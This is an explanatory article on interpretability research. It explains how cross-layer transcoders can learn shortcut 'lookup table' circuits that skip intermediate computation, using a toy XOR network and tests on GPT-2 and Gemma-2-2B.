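Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one strong response for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. The weak responses are side effects of superposition, and copying them would make the transcoder harder to read. Olah offers Jacobian matching as a preliminary idea. The method also compares responses only near the training inputs, so the transcoder and the layer it replaces may still disagree far from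 them.

### Skipping the second step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in a further way, by leaving out a whole step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is either 1 or −1. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

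*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and *i* is 0.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, but with only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four cancel values when one of the pairs matches. The transcoder is therefore a lookup table with no second step. Separate transcoders for each layer correctly recovered the second step, which computes *i* from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

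Setting *e* to zero between the layers in the example above exposes the difference. In the original, the sum drops to 1 and *i* becomes 0. In the cross-layer version, a first-layer feature has already supplied the 1 for *i*, so the answer doesn't change. This also limits the argument from sorting algorithms, because the transcoder matched the original's state after every layer without computing each state from the one before.

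### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

The penalty applies to active features, and extra decoder vectors add almost nothing to it. Once a first-layer feature is active, it can also write to later layers, which avoids the penalty for activating new features there.

The version that Ameisen and colleagues use does include the decoder vectors, but it concatenates them and measures the length of the result. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4, and this difference grows with the number of layers.

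When the answer is true, the lookup table in the toy model needs one active feature, while a faithful version needs three. But averaged over all 16 inputs, a faithful transcoder with one feature per neuron would need only 1.25 active features, provided it can add a constant to its output. The trained transcoder used about two. The penalty on active features therefore explains why training can favor shortcuts, but it probably doesn't fully explain what happened in this network.

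### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on the smallest GPT-2 and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured how much each layer's features contributed to the chosen token. Nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it grew steadily with depth with per-layer transcoders.

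Both patterns fit the theory, but they could also have a harmless explanation. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to record a concept once, where it first appears, and a feature that really persists from the first layer to the tenth looks the same as one that skips the layers between. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two different teams, so other training differences may have contributed to the result.

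In intervention tests by Ameisen and colleagues, neither design was clearly better. Per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after a change, but in the largest ones errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

The most detailed case uses the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT software licence. Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders suggest that much of this prediction comes from general language circuits, with a small correction from memory. One group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the second group. In its explanation, the words of the licence lead almost directly to "sell", as if the model had memorised the text.

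To check the verb-list features, the team generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features activated where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Pushing their activations below zero made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the features affect the prediction, and therefore that the cross-layer explanation leaves something out. It is weaker evidence for the per-layer explanation as a whole. The team concedes that Gemma might use a lookup table, and that the structure in between might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

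One critic thought the licence example showed only that this transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss function encourages such misses, but agreed that they need more cases. As part of the dispute over whether hidden differences matter, another critic asked for an input on which the toy network and its replacement give different outputs. The two match on all 16 training inputs, but might differ on other numbers. With *a* = 2, *b* = −2 and *c* = *d* = 1, *e* is 3 and the original outputs 2, although *c* and *d* match. A table fitted to inputs of 1 and −1 need not give the same output.

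The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the reduction in the penalty, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers. They considered the first option the most promising near-term experiment. A reader who had already tried something similar on Qwen 3, an open family of language models, saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.
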